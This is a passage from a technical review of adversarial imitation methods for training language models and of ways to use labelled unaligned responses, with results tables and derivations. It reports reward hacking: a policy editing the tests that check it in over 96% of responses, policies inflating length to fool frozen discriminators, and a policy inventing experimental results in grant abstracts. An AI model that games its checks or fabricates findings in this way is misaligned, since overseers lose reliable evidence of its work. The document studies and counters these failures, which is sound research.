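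Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs no separate discriminator. In each round, the current model answers every prompt in the SFT dataset. Training then applies a loss like DPO's, with the demonstration as the preferred response, the model's own answer as the rejected one and the current model as the reference. The policy's change in log probability serves as the discriminator's score, and training pushes it to be larger for the demonstration than for the model's own answer. Once the model's answers follow the same distribution as the demonstrations, no further change lowers the loss on average. One form of SPIN is provably equivalent to SFT, so it is unclear what the extra rounds add.

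### GAD: imitating a stronger model

Developers often fine-tune a small model on text from a larger one whose token probabilities they cannot see. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which uses adversarial imitation for this. The demonstrations were GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts, and the small models were Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

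GAD's discriminator is a reward model built from a copy of the policy. It trains on the Bradley–Terry loss, with GPT-5's answer as the preferred response and the policy's as the rejected one. Its raw score is the policy's reward. Both models first train for one pass through the data, the policy by SFT and the discriminator on the policy's answers.

GPT-4o rated the final responses. On held-out prompts, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after SFT and 52.1 after GAD, slightly above GPT-5-Chat's 51.7. On Dolly, a set of instructions from another source, SFT lowered the score from 49.1 to 48.2 and GAD raised it to 50.4. Human raters also preferred GAD to SFT in most comparisons.

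Length may explain part of the gain. GAD's answers to the held-out prompts averaged 439 tokens, compared with 319 after SFT and 329 for its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. The policy therefore failed to match its teacher on length, one of the easiest properties to measure, and graders often reward longer answers. Chi and colleagues also chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score, subject to a limit on length.

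The SFT model shared more short word sequences with GPT-5 than the GAD model did, but it scored lower. In a small simulation where the teacher's output distribution had several peaks and the student could represent only one, SFT spread the student's probability across all ten outcomes, while GAD concentrated it on a region the student could match.

### RARO: comparing answers in pairs

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) aims to train models to reason when the dataset contains only final answers. The exact SFT loss requires the total probability of an answer, which is a sum over every reasoning text that could lead to it. There are far too many such texts to compute this sum, so the exact loss can't be used.

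They instead look for a reward whose KL-regularised optimum, π_ref exp(*r*/β)/*Z*, makes the expert answers as probable as possible. The logarithm of that formula contains *r*/β and −log *Z*. Differentiating both with respect to the reward's parameters φ gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{experts}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big]\Big)$$

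Each update therefore raises the reward for expert answers and lowers it for the policy's answers, as in training a discriminator. The policy trains on the current reward and approximates the optimal policy for that reward.

A discriminator that judges one answer at a time becomes little better than chance as the policy approaches the experts. Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO) therefore gives the discriminator an expert answer and a policy answer together. It reasons about them, then picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. One language model serves as both policy and discriminator, and RL trains it in both roles. The discriminator's reward is 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate value for a tie. With a tie reward of 0.55, the best value tried for one mathematics task, choosing has a higher expected reward than declaring a tie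 only when the discriminator is more than 55% likely to be right. The policy gets a reward of 1 when the discriminator mistakes its answer for the expert's, and a partial reward for a tie.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, a puzzle in which four integers have to make 24, on the DeepMath collection of mathematics problems, and on poetry, where GPT-5 compared the model's poem with an expert's:

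| Training | Countdown accuracy, 1.5B model | DeepMath accuracy, 7B model | Wins against expert poems, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| SFT, then DPO against own samples | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| RL on a verifiable reward | 57.7% | 66.2% | none available |

The DPO runs work much like SPIN, and even the best of three rounds did not improve on SFT in these tests. RARO came close to training with the verifiable reward on Countdown, where checking an answer is easy, but fell nearly nine points short on DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding one.

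Much of RARO's advantage over SFT comes from reasoning before the answer. The SFT model solved 40.7% of the Countdown puzzles at every token limit, since SFT on answers alone does not teach a model to use extra tokens. RARO solved 33.1% when limited to 256 tokens and 61.3% when limited to 4,096.

### VARL: a discriminator alongside a verifier

A program can check whether code works but not whether a colleague would want to read it. Damani and colleagues' method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), multiplies the result of the check by *D*, so the reward is *D* if a response passes and zero if it fails. This is one reason to use *D* rather than the average logit, which is never positive. Multiplying by the average logit could give a response that passes a lower reward than one that fails.

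In the bug-fixing experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 22,000 faulty Python programs, with human fixes as the demonstrations. VARL raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as the human ones. RL on the tests alone gave about the same accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to. SFT produced small edits that often failed.

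Damani and colleagues also trained a policy on the discriminator's score alone. The policy learned to make small edits, but its accuracy did not improve. They reason that a discriminator can detect the size of an edit directly, whereas correctness is only implicit in the demonstrations.

For stories, the check was another language model's preference between the policy's story and a human one. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by a stronger model not used in training. RL on the preference alone led to a slightly higher win rate but produced much more uniform stories. More than half of these had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories.

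Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator for this task short descriptions of the stories' plot, style and tone, written by another model, instead of the stories themselves. Given full stories, the discriminator relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories grew and shrank wildly during training. Using descriptions steadied training, but required deciding in advance which properties count.

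The third experiment used Countdown-Code, in which a model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target and write the expression into a Python file, but can also edit the test that checks the result. When trained with RL on the test result, the model learned to cheat in over 96% of responses, even with a KL penalty towards the SFT model. Under VARL, the cheating rate rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

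The formula for *D*\* suggests why. Damani and colleagues deliberately included cheating in 10% of the demonstrations. If the policy cheats half the time, the best discriminator gives a cheating response a score of about 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17, and the score falls as the policy cheats more often. Multiplying the test reward by this score removes most of it. Adding the two scores worked much worse here, because a cheating response still received the full point for passing the test. The protection depends on demonstrations that mostly avoid the unwanted behaviour.

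### RAL: a discriminator as the only reward

Bou and colleagues' method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), drops the verifier. The discriminator, which they call a judge, is a separate language model that receives the prompt and one final answer, without the reasoning. It outputs a single token, A for a demonstration or B for a generated answer. The reward is the probability of A, and malformed responses get zero.

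Three tasks had checkable answers, and Bou and colleagues used the checks only for evaluation. The policy multiplied four-digit numbers, solved Countdown-Code puzzles, or worked out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. The table gives scores on held-out problems, with the discriminator's size in brackets:

| Task and policy size | SFT | Verifiable reward | RAL, discriminator as large as the policy | RAL, larger discriminator |
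|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0.6B | 0.5 | 93.8 | 86.1 (0.6B) | 94.9 (4B) |
| Countdown-Code, 1.7B | 44.9 | 85.8 | 71.8 (1.7B) | 87.8 (32B) |
| Molecular formulas, 8B | 94.5 | 67.9 | 77.3 (8B) | 81.6 (32B) |

The first and last rows are percentages of correct answers. The Countdown-Code scores also include partial credit of 0.2 for each well-formed but wrong answer, so they overstate accuracy.

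RAL's 94-point lead over SFT on multiplication is weak evidence about imitation itself, because Bou and colleagues tested the SFT models with reasoning switched off. The SFT model had to write each product directly, while the RAL policy could work it out first. On molecular formulas, where answering directly seems to be enough, SFT scored 13 points higher.

RAL's narrow leads over the verifiable reward in the first two rows are within the margin of error, and RAL trained for longer. Its lead on molecular formulas is clear. A yes-or-no reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from when all eight attempts at a problem fail, but the discriminator could still score some wrong answers higher than others. The discriminator's scores tracked the size of the error even though it was never given the errors, and larger discriminators tracked it more closely.

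In a test of RAL on a task with no correctness check, a 32-billion-parameter policy, trained against a 235-billion-parameter discriminator, wrote abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals from their titles. Evaluators who had or were working towards biomedical PhDs saw a real and a generated abstract and tried to pick the generated one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for the policy before RAL training and 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The margin of error is about nine points, so 55% is not distinguishable from guessing. Five language models acting as evaluators chose wrongly 35% of the time for the trained policy and at most 4% of the time for the untrained policy and the other systems.

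Generated text can look real and still be false. One generated abstract that misled all five language models reports that the applicants' nanomedicine had already worked in mice. The policy was given only the title, so it invented this result. Real abstracts often mention preliminary findings, and a discriminator without access to the facts rewards invented findings as much as real ones.

### Co-trained and frozen discriminators

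A discriminator that stops learning becomes an ordinary fixed reward model. It ranks responses by ρ/π, where π is the last policy it was trained against, so it can give its highest scores to responses that policy almost never wrote. An answer with a probability of 0.01 among the demonstrations and 0.0001 under the old policy scores 0.99, above the 0.83 of "Ask her first". The new policy can produce that answer constantly without losing any reward.

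Chi and colleagues tested this by training a discriminator on the SFT model's answers and freezing it. After about 300 steps, the policy was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. With GAD's co-trained discriminator, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

Bou and colleagues saw a stranger failure when they trained policies to write research abstracts. The demonstrations were all biomedical, but the policy's prompt did not mention a field. One policy trained against a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5, which compared each generated abstract with a real one and whose instructions specified that the real ones were biomedical. The reward rose steadily, but by the end, 125 of 128 abstracts described the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a topic in environmental toxicology. With a co-trained discriminator, nearly all abstracts became biomedical, and their variety recovered after an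 early dip. Besides being frozen, Haiku differed from the discriminator in that it gave yes-or-no verdicts on pairs and had never been trained on this dataset.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) has the cleanest comparison and is the most relevant to values. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 helpful and harmless demonstration replies to HH-RLHF prompts, half for adults and half for children. The discriminator was a logistic regression on eight features: another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, five topic proportions, and length. The reward was log *D*. After SFT on the demonstrations, a 3-billion-parameter model beat the original 79.0% of the time, excluding ties. Further RL raised this to 85.8% when the discriminator was regularly refitted, but lowered it to 58.1% when the discriminator was frozen.

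Because the features have names, Wiliński and colleagues could see that the frozen discriminator gave longer responses higher scores. The policy's average response length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the discriminator ended up rating the policy's responses as more like demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. Refitting the discriminator held the average near 650 tokens. When they removed length from the features, the frozen discriminator reached 83.7% and the refitted one 84.6%, so nearly all the benefit of refitting came from stopping the policy from raising its score with longer responses.

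The refitted discriminator's advantage over SFT is less general than its advantage over a frozen discriminator. When training started from the original model without SFT, the refitted discriminator reached 72.1%, below SFT. With Gemma 3 4B, it raised SFT's 50.1% to 61.8%, but maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings reached 75.9%. The same method had lowered the Qwen model's result after SFT from 79.0% to 73.8%. A single language model judged all these comparisons.

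### Keeping the two models in balance

If the discriminator can easily tell the policy's responses from demonstrations, its scores are of little use for training the policy. When it classifies every response in a group as generated with near certainty, the scores are all close to zero and the differences between them may be mostly noise. RAL therefore skips the discriminator's update whenever a moving average of its accuracy exceeds a threshold, 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks. After 20 or 50 skipped updates in a row, RAL updates the discriminator anyway to keep it current with the policy. VARL uses a similar rule with a threshold of 80%.

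A discriminator that is too weak also fails. A 7-billion-parameter policy scored 50.8 with GAD's initial round of discriminator training and 49.0 without it, below SFT's 49.2.

Results differ on discriminator size. In RAL, larger discriminators consistently trained better policies. In GAD, replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the policy's score from 48.9 to 47.8. GAD updates its discriminator on every batch, so a larger one may have become too strong relative to the policy. The tasks also differ, since recognising a correct product takes more ability than recognising GPT-5's style.

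The discriminator can also forget. The policy may find a trick, drop it when the discriminator learns to detect it, and return to it once the discriminator has stopped seeing examples. Cai and colleagues observed this cycling and addressed it with replay, drawing half of the discriminator's training pairs from earlier in training. Without replay, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as SFT. VARL draws half of the policy responses in each discriminator batch from recent output and half at random from all output so far.

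For the grant abstracts, RAL combined replay with a slowly changing reward. The rewards come from a second copy of the discriminator, which moves 0.5% of the way towards the trained copy at each update. The discriminator's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered as the policy found new ways to resemble the real ones, but its accuracy on old abstracts stayed high. The policy's success rate still fluctuated. RARO's rewards also oscillated on poetry, so none of these measures fully stabilises training on open-ended text.

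### Can a discriminator alone teach correctness?

Damani and colleagues found that a discriminator alone did not improve bug fixing, but Bou and colleagues found that a discriminator could replace a verifier. In theory, it should work in both cases, because if every demonstrated fix passes its tests, a failing fix has ρ = 0 and the best discriminator scores it 0. The two results differ on how close a trained discriminator comes to that ideal.

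Correctness is unusually easy to learn in multiplication because each problem has a single right answer and a string of digits leaves little room for style. A bug, however, can have many good fixes, and once the policy has learned to make small edits, telling a working fix from a failing one requires working out what the program does.

The task can't be the whole explanation, though, because both groups also ran Countdown-Code with the discriminator as the only reward:

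| | Damani and colleagues | Bou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Little gain in accuracy over SFT | Scores of 71.8 to 87.8, against 44.9 for SFT |
| Policy at the start | Qwen2.5-3B after SFT | Qwen3-1.7B, already able to reason at length |
| Discriminator | 3B | 1.7B to 32B |
| Responses sampled | About 120,000 | About 2 million in the first 4,000 steps |
| Longest response | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
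| Demonstrations | 10% cheat | All checked and correct |

The far longer training and the stronger starting model are more likely causes of the difference than discriminator size alone, since Bou and colleagues' smallest discriminator was smaller than Damani and colleagues'. RARO's results suggest that the discriminator's ability also matters. Its discriminator was no larger than the policy but reasoned before choosing. Without that reasoning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath dropped to the level of SFT.

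Bou and colleagues also described correct answers in some of the discriminators' instructions. The instructions for multiplication described the demonstrations as exact products, and those for Countdown-Code listed what makes a solution valid. A pretrained model told to look for correct answers can use what it already knows about arithmetic, so the reward did not come from the demonstrations alone. However, RAL still improved accuracy on molecular formulas, where the instructions contained no such description.

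Moral advice is more like bug fixing than multiplication, because many different answers are acceptable and a bad answer can have the same length and tone as a good one.

Repeating the bug-fixing experiment without the tests in the reward would settle most of this. The runs would start from the same model, use instructions that do not mention correctness, and vary the discriminator's size and the number of training steps separately. The hidden tests would measure accuracy. A smaller experiment could come first. It would use pairs of fixes to the same bug, one passing and one failing, that change the same number of tokens, and count how often the discriminator scores the passing fix higher. If large, long-trained discriminators did no better than chance, the policy would have to learn correctness from running the code. If they improved steadily and the policy's accuracy rose with them, Damani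 and colleagues' negative result would be due to a small discriminator and a short run.

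## What to do with unaligned responses in the training data

Adversarial imitation doesn't require unaligned responses, but many datasets contain them, labeled as such. A developer who ignored the labels and ran SFT on the whole dataset would get a model that writes both aligned and unaligned responses.

For a given prompt, let $p_+(y)$ be the probability of response *y* among the aligned responses, $p_-(y)$ its probability among the unaligned ones, and *w* the aligned share of the data. A record drawn at random then contains *y* with probability

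$$m(y) = w\,p_+(y) + (1-w)\,p_-(y)$$

The SFT loss does not use the labels, so its average depends only on *m*:

$$-\sum_y m(y)\log \pi(y) = -\sum_y m(y)\log m(y) + \mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals *m*. With enough data and capacity, the model therefore reproduces the mixture.

Suppose the dataset has three answers to the question about the neighbour's flat: "Ask her first", "It depends how well you know her" and "Go ahead". Their probabilities are (0.6, 0.4, 0) among the aligned responses and (0, 0.4, 0.6) among the unaligned ones. The middle answer appears in both because labelers disagree about it. If half the data is aligned, the model learns (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and tells 30% of users who ask to go ahead. Even if 95% of the data were aligned, it would do so 3% of the time, or 30,000 times if a million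 users asked.

### Five ways to use the labels

| Treatment of the unaligned responses | What the model can learn | What it can't learn from this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | What aligned responses look like | Which similar responses to avoid |
| Label them in the text | Both kinds, and which label goes with which | To stop being able to write the unaligned kind |
| Penalise them | Which responses to make rarer | What to write instead |
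| Train a scorer on both parts | How to tell the two apart, possibly in new responses too | How to write, until the policy trains on the scores |
| Give them as drafts to correct | How to turn a bad response into a good one | How to answer well without a draft |

Dropping the unaligned responses is the obvious baseline, and it gives the model the aligned distribution, (0.6, 0.4, 0). But it wastes half the data and relies on the model to generalise correctly from good examples alone. Hong and colleagues showed that this can fail when they found that SFT on preferred responses also raised the probability of rejected ones.

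Labelling keeps all the data. The developer puts a marker for "aligned" or "unaligned" before each response and runs ordinary SFT. The model learns $p_+$ after the "aligned" marker and $p_-$ after the other, and in use the program always supplies the "aligned" marker. With a perfect fit, the result is again (0.6, 0.4, 0). This method may help the network learn more about the subject, since it also trains on the unaligned responses. But the model remains fully able to write unaligned responses, and anyone who can change the marker can ask for them.

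Correction, the approach behind *Second Thoughts are Best*, needs an aligned counterpart for each unaligned response, which many datasets lack.

### Why a perfect scorer only matches filtering

In the ideal case, using a scorer gives exactly the same model as filtering, although the scorer seems to have an advantage because it learns from both halves of the data.

Let *f*(*y*) be a perfect classifier's probability that *y* is aligned. By Bayes' rule, this is the aligned part of the mixture divided by the whole:

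$$f(y) = \frac{w\,p_+(y)}{m(y)}$$

For the three answers, *f* is 1, 0.5 and 0. Now take the mixture-trained model as the reference model, use log *f* as the reward, and set the weight of the KL penalty to β. The optimum of KL-regularised RL multiplies each reference probability by exp(*r*/β), which here is *f* to the power 1/β:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto m(y)\, f(y)^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 1 the product *m*(*y*)*f*(*y*) is *w* $p_+(y)$. Its sum over all responses is *w*, so dividing by the sum leaves $p_+(y)$. Training a model on the mixture, training a classifier and running RL therefore produce the same distribution that SFT on the filtered data would have given directly.

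For the three answers, the products at β = 1 are 0.3 × 1, 0.4 × 0.5 and 0.3 × 0, or (0.3, 0.2, 0), which rescale to (0.6, 0.4, 0). Setting β = 0.5 squares the classifier's probabilities, so the products become (0.3, 0.1, 0), which rescale to (0.75, 0.25, 0).

| β | "Ask her first" | "It depends" | "Go ahead" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
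| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0 |

The zeros are an idealisation. A real classifier might give "Go ahead" a probability of 0.01, in which case the answer would keep a probability of 0.6% at β = 1. If the reward is *f* itself, a natural choice for a classifier, instead of log *f*, β = 1 gives (0.46, 0.37, 0.17), which is much worse than filtering. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the probability of "Ask her first" to 99%.

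Any gain over filtering must therefore come from weighting sharper than β = 1, from a scorer or penalty that generalises better than SFT on the aligned half, or from scoring responses the current policy writes that are not in the dataset.

### Sharper weighting

Lowering β below 1 favours the responses that the classifier is surest are aligned. A developer can get the same effect from SFT by keeping only the aligned records and weighting each one's loss by $f^{1/\beta - 1}$, since $m f^{1/\beta}$ equals *w* $p_+ f^{1/\beta - 1}$. At β = 0.5 the weight is *f*, and (0.6, 0.4, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0), or (0.75, 0.25, 0) after rescaling. The unaligned responses still contribute, because they are needed to train the classifier, but the policy can be trained without RL.

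Repeated filtering also sharpens the model's distribution. If a developer samples from the filtered model and has the same labelers judge the samples, filtering again multiplies the probabilities by *f* once more.

Whether sharpening is an improvement depends on why *f* is 0.5 for "It depends". If half the labelers made a mistake, the model has lost some good answers. If the answer really is worse than "Ask her first", the model has improved. If people have different values, the model now favours the answer that nobody objects to. Labelers often disagree in preference data, as InstructGPT's did.

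In mathematics, by contrast, a reliable answer checker makes *f* either 0 or 1, so raising *f* to a power does not change it. Most of the recent experiments on negative examples use such checkers, so sharpening the weights this way cannot explain their results.

### How penalties work and how they go wrong

The most direct use of an unaligned response is to lower its probability. Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training for this purpose in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019). Their concern was repetition, so the tokens to avoid were mostly ones that had already appeared in the text. For a token with probability *p*, the penalty is −log(1 − *p*), which is 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and almost zero at *p* = 0.01. The combined loss, in the notation of *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023), is

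$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}$$

where the first term is the ordinary SFT loss, the second adds up the penalties, and α sets their weight. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) also describes a version in which the model continues a passage and the penalty falls on tokens in repeated phrases. Training then alternates equally between these updates and ordinary SFT.

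In the three-answer example, unlikelihood training applied to whole responses with α = 1 has its optimum at (0.71, 0.29, 0). It removes "Go ahead" and makes the disputed answer somewhat rarer than filtering does.

#### A loss with no lower limit

*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss has no lower bound if we simply reverse the sign of the SFT loss for unaligned responses and add log π(*y*). As the probability of an unaligned response approaches zero, its logarithm approaches negative infinity, and so does the loss.

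The three answers, with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, show what this does to the good responses. The terms for the disputed answer cancel, leaving a loss proportional to 0.6 log *c* − 0.6 log *a*. If training cuts the probability of "Go ahead" from one in a million to one in 60 million, which no user would notice, the loss falls by as much as it would rise if "Ask her first" dropped from 60% to 1%. The optimiser can therefore lower the loss by suppressing a bad answer whose probability is already negligible, even as the good answer becomes far less likely.

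RIFT (Reward Informed Fine-Tuning) replaces log π(*y*) with π(*y*) for negative examples, so the penalty can't fall below zero. The formula covers whole responses, but a 500-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 10⁻²³, so penalizing that probability would have almost no effect. Liu and colleagues discuss the penalty in terms of tokens, so in practice it is presumably applied to each token.

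The three penalties differ in where they push hardest. The table gives the downward push on the token's raw score, from which the network computes its probability:

| Token's probability | log *p* | −log(1 − *p*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The logarithmic penalty pushes hardest on tokens to which the model already assigns low probability, unlikelihood training on tokens with high probability, and the linear penalty on tokens in between.

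Liu and colleagues favour the linear penalty and argue that confident errors need a strong push, but this penalty barely moves a token whose probability *p* is near 1. They also argue that −log(1 − *p*) makes training unstable because it grows without limit as *p* approaches 1, but its push on the raw score never exceeds 1. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, analyse the same linear penalty and count its weak push on confident tokens as an advantage, because such tokens are often just grammar, which good responses need too. The two groups favour the penalty for nearly opposite reasons, and Zhu and colleagues' account fits the gradient better. The weak push also means that the penalty will be slow to correct a model that has become confident in an unaligned answer.

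#### Good responses lose probability too

When training lowers the probability of one token, that probability goes mainly to the tokens that were already most likely. Suppose the first token of the answer is "Sure" with probability 0.6, "Go" with 0.2 and "Ask" with 0.2, and training penalises "Go" with the logarithmic penalty. One step of size 1 lowers the raw score of "Go" by 0.8, and raises that of "Sure" by 0.6 and that of "Ask" by 0.2. The new probabilities are 0.77 for "Sure", 0.06 for "Go" and 0.17 for "Ask". "Ask", the good token, has become less likely even though its raw score rose, because the score of "Sure" rose more. If "Sure" usually leads to permission, the penalty has made the model worse.

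Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, call this probability squeezing, a term they take from Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland. The penalty contains no target, so what replaces the penalised text depends on the model's existing preferences.

Penalizing a whole response also penalizes wording it shares with good responses. Most of the tokens in "Go ahead, just clean up before she gets back" are harmless, but the penalty applies to all of them. DPO pairs the penalty with a good response to the same prompt, which helps shift probability toward better responses, though DPO can still make the preferred response less probable.

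### Do negative examples improve generalisation?

The identity assumes that SFT fits the aligned distribution perfectly. But real datasets are small, and the model might learn something from the unaligned half that applies to prompts outside the training data.

#### RIFT against filtering

RIFT allows a fairly direct test, because it and the filtering baseline start from the same samples. Liu and colleagues had each model write eight answers to 3,000 problems from MATH or 4,000 from NuminaMath, two collections of mathematics problems. Filtering trained on the correct answers only. RIFT also used the incorrect ones, with a reward of −0.2 against +1 for correct answers. The scores are average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks:

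| Model | Problems | Correct samples | Untrained | Filtering | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 66% | 22.5 | 25.6 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 71% | 29.0 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 85% | 29.5 | 42.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath | 35% | 22.5 | 35.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | NuminaMath | 33% | 29.0 | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | NuminaMath | 64% | 29.5 | 39.0 | 42.9 |

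RIFT is ahead in every row, usually by two to four points. The 11-point lead in the first row is probably due to a poor filtering run. Filtering improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model by only 3 points with about 16,000 correct answers from MATH, but by 13 points with 11,000 from NuminaMath. RIFT reached about 37 both times.

Even the smaller leads may not be due to the incorrect answers. The filtering runs used five times RIFT's learning rate and different training software. Changing the negative reward from −0.2 to −0.5 or −0.8 made no clear difference, with averages of 37.5, 36.8 and 37.2 over three runs each. Setting it to zero would have been more informative, because that turns RIFT into filtering while keeping everything else the same.

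Liu and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. RIFT averaged 33.2 on three general benchmarks, compared with 31.4 for DPO and 28.0 for the model before this training. They didn't include a filtering run, so these results don't show whether the rejected responses helped.

#### Plausible and implausible mistakes

Some negative examples may be more useful than others. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained one copy of a model on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, then scored each candidate answer by the difference between the two log-likelihoods. DExperts uses the same contrast to guide generation. On ARC, a set of school science questions, plausible but wrong answers were the most useful negative examples. Even irrelevant answers from a different dataset brought accuracy to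 70%, above the SFT model's. But the model only had to choose the right answer from those offered, which is easier than writing it.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested how the plausibility of wrong solutions affects the training of a generative model. They used RL with a reversed reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model to produce convincing solutions with wrong final answers. The reward required a readable format and a wrong answer, and gave extra credit for reasoning that a reward model and a language-model judge rated highly. They then ran DPO on models that had already been through RL, using each model's own correct solutions as the preferred responses and wrong solutions from various sources as the rejected ones.

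The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks and two science benchmarks. These differ from the published averages, which are the sum of the seven scores divided by eight.

| Training after RL | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| SFT on wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| DPO, ordinary wrong samples | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO, wrong solutions from a simpler judge-based reward | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
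| DPO, plausible wrong solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Plausible mistakes worked better as negative examples than ordinary ones for all three models, but they improved on the RL model by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. Every other source of negative examples made the models worse. The evidence that good negative examples help is therefore weaker than the evidence that poor ones do harm.

A further test shows that mislabelling can make a model worse. Di and colleagues applied DPO to the original 7-billion-parameter model without requiring the "wrong" solutions to be wrong. Its average on the mathematics benchmarks was 27.0, compared with 34.5 with the requirement and 33.3 without further training. Unaligned labels are less reliable than an answer check, so some aligned responses will probably be among the negative examples, and penalising them will teach the model to avoid them.

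Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* that DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses usually restored a compromised model's safety better than SFT on safe responses alone, but somewhat reduced the model's general ability.

#### When imitating wrong answers helps

Plain SFT on incorrect reasoning, with no penalty and no label, can also improve a model. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, had Qwen3-8B write solutions to mathematics problems and to general-knowledge questions from MMLU. They sorted the solutions by whether the final answer matched the reference, and fine-tuned other models on the correct ones, the incorrect ones or both. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 41.0 on mathematics and 44.5 on general reasoning before training, were as follows:

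| Source of the problems | Solutions used | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Correct | 53.5 | 51.4 |
| Mathematics | Incorrect | 53.5 | 66.2 |
| Mathematics | Both | 52.7 | 65.6 |
| MMLU | Correct | 50.4 | 65.0 |
| MMLU | Incorrect | 54.1 | 62.2 |
| MMLU | Both | 50.5 | 65.2 |

Models trained on incorrect mathematics solutions did as well in mathematics as those trained on correct ones, and scored almost 15 points higher in general reasoning. Tian and colleagues point out that a solution with a wrong answer often contains many valid steps. They also found that the loss on incorrect solutions fell more slowly and that the resulting models explored more alternatives while reasoning. They suggest that this variety prevents overfitting. Their training method, GLOW, gives more weight to examples whose loss has fallen little since the previous pass through the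 data. Using GLOW on both correct and incorrect solutions raised the general reasoning score from 65.6 to 67.3.

But many of the "incorrect" solutions may have been correct. When Tian and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the errors, it put 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics solutions (71%) under "evaluation system". Di and colleagues, who reuse the scheme, define this category as wrong reference answers and failures to read the model's answer. Only 23% of the incorrect MMLU solutions fell into it, and training on incorrect solutions had a much smaller benefit with that data. Averaged over five models, training on incorrect MMLU solutions gave mathematics scores about 2 points higher than training on correct ones, but the 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower.

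Formatting may also account for some of the large gaps. The untrained Llama model scored 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 10%, so the benchmark scores depend partly on whether the model states its answer in a form the scoring program can read. In Di and colleagues' experiments, SFT on incorrect solutions lowered the average score of all three models, which had already been through RL.

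The finding is unlikely to apply to unaligned responses. Mistakes in mathematics vary, so a model can learn the valid steps without learning any particular wrong answer. Unaligned responses to a moral question, however, tend to reach the same conclusion, and a model that imitates them will learn it, as the mixture result predicts.

#### What the penalty contributes during training

Wang and colleagues studied how the good and bad halves of the data affect the model at different points in training. At each checkpoint before the end, they calculated whether a small update on the preferred responses alone, or on the penalty alone, would make the finished model's responses to held-out prompts more probable.

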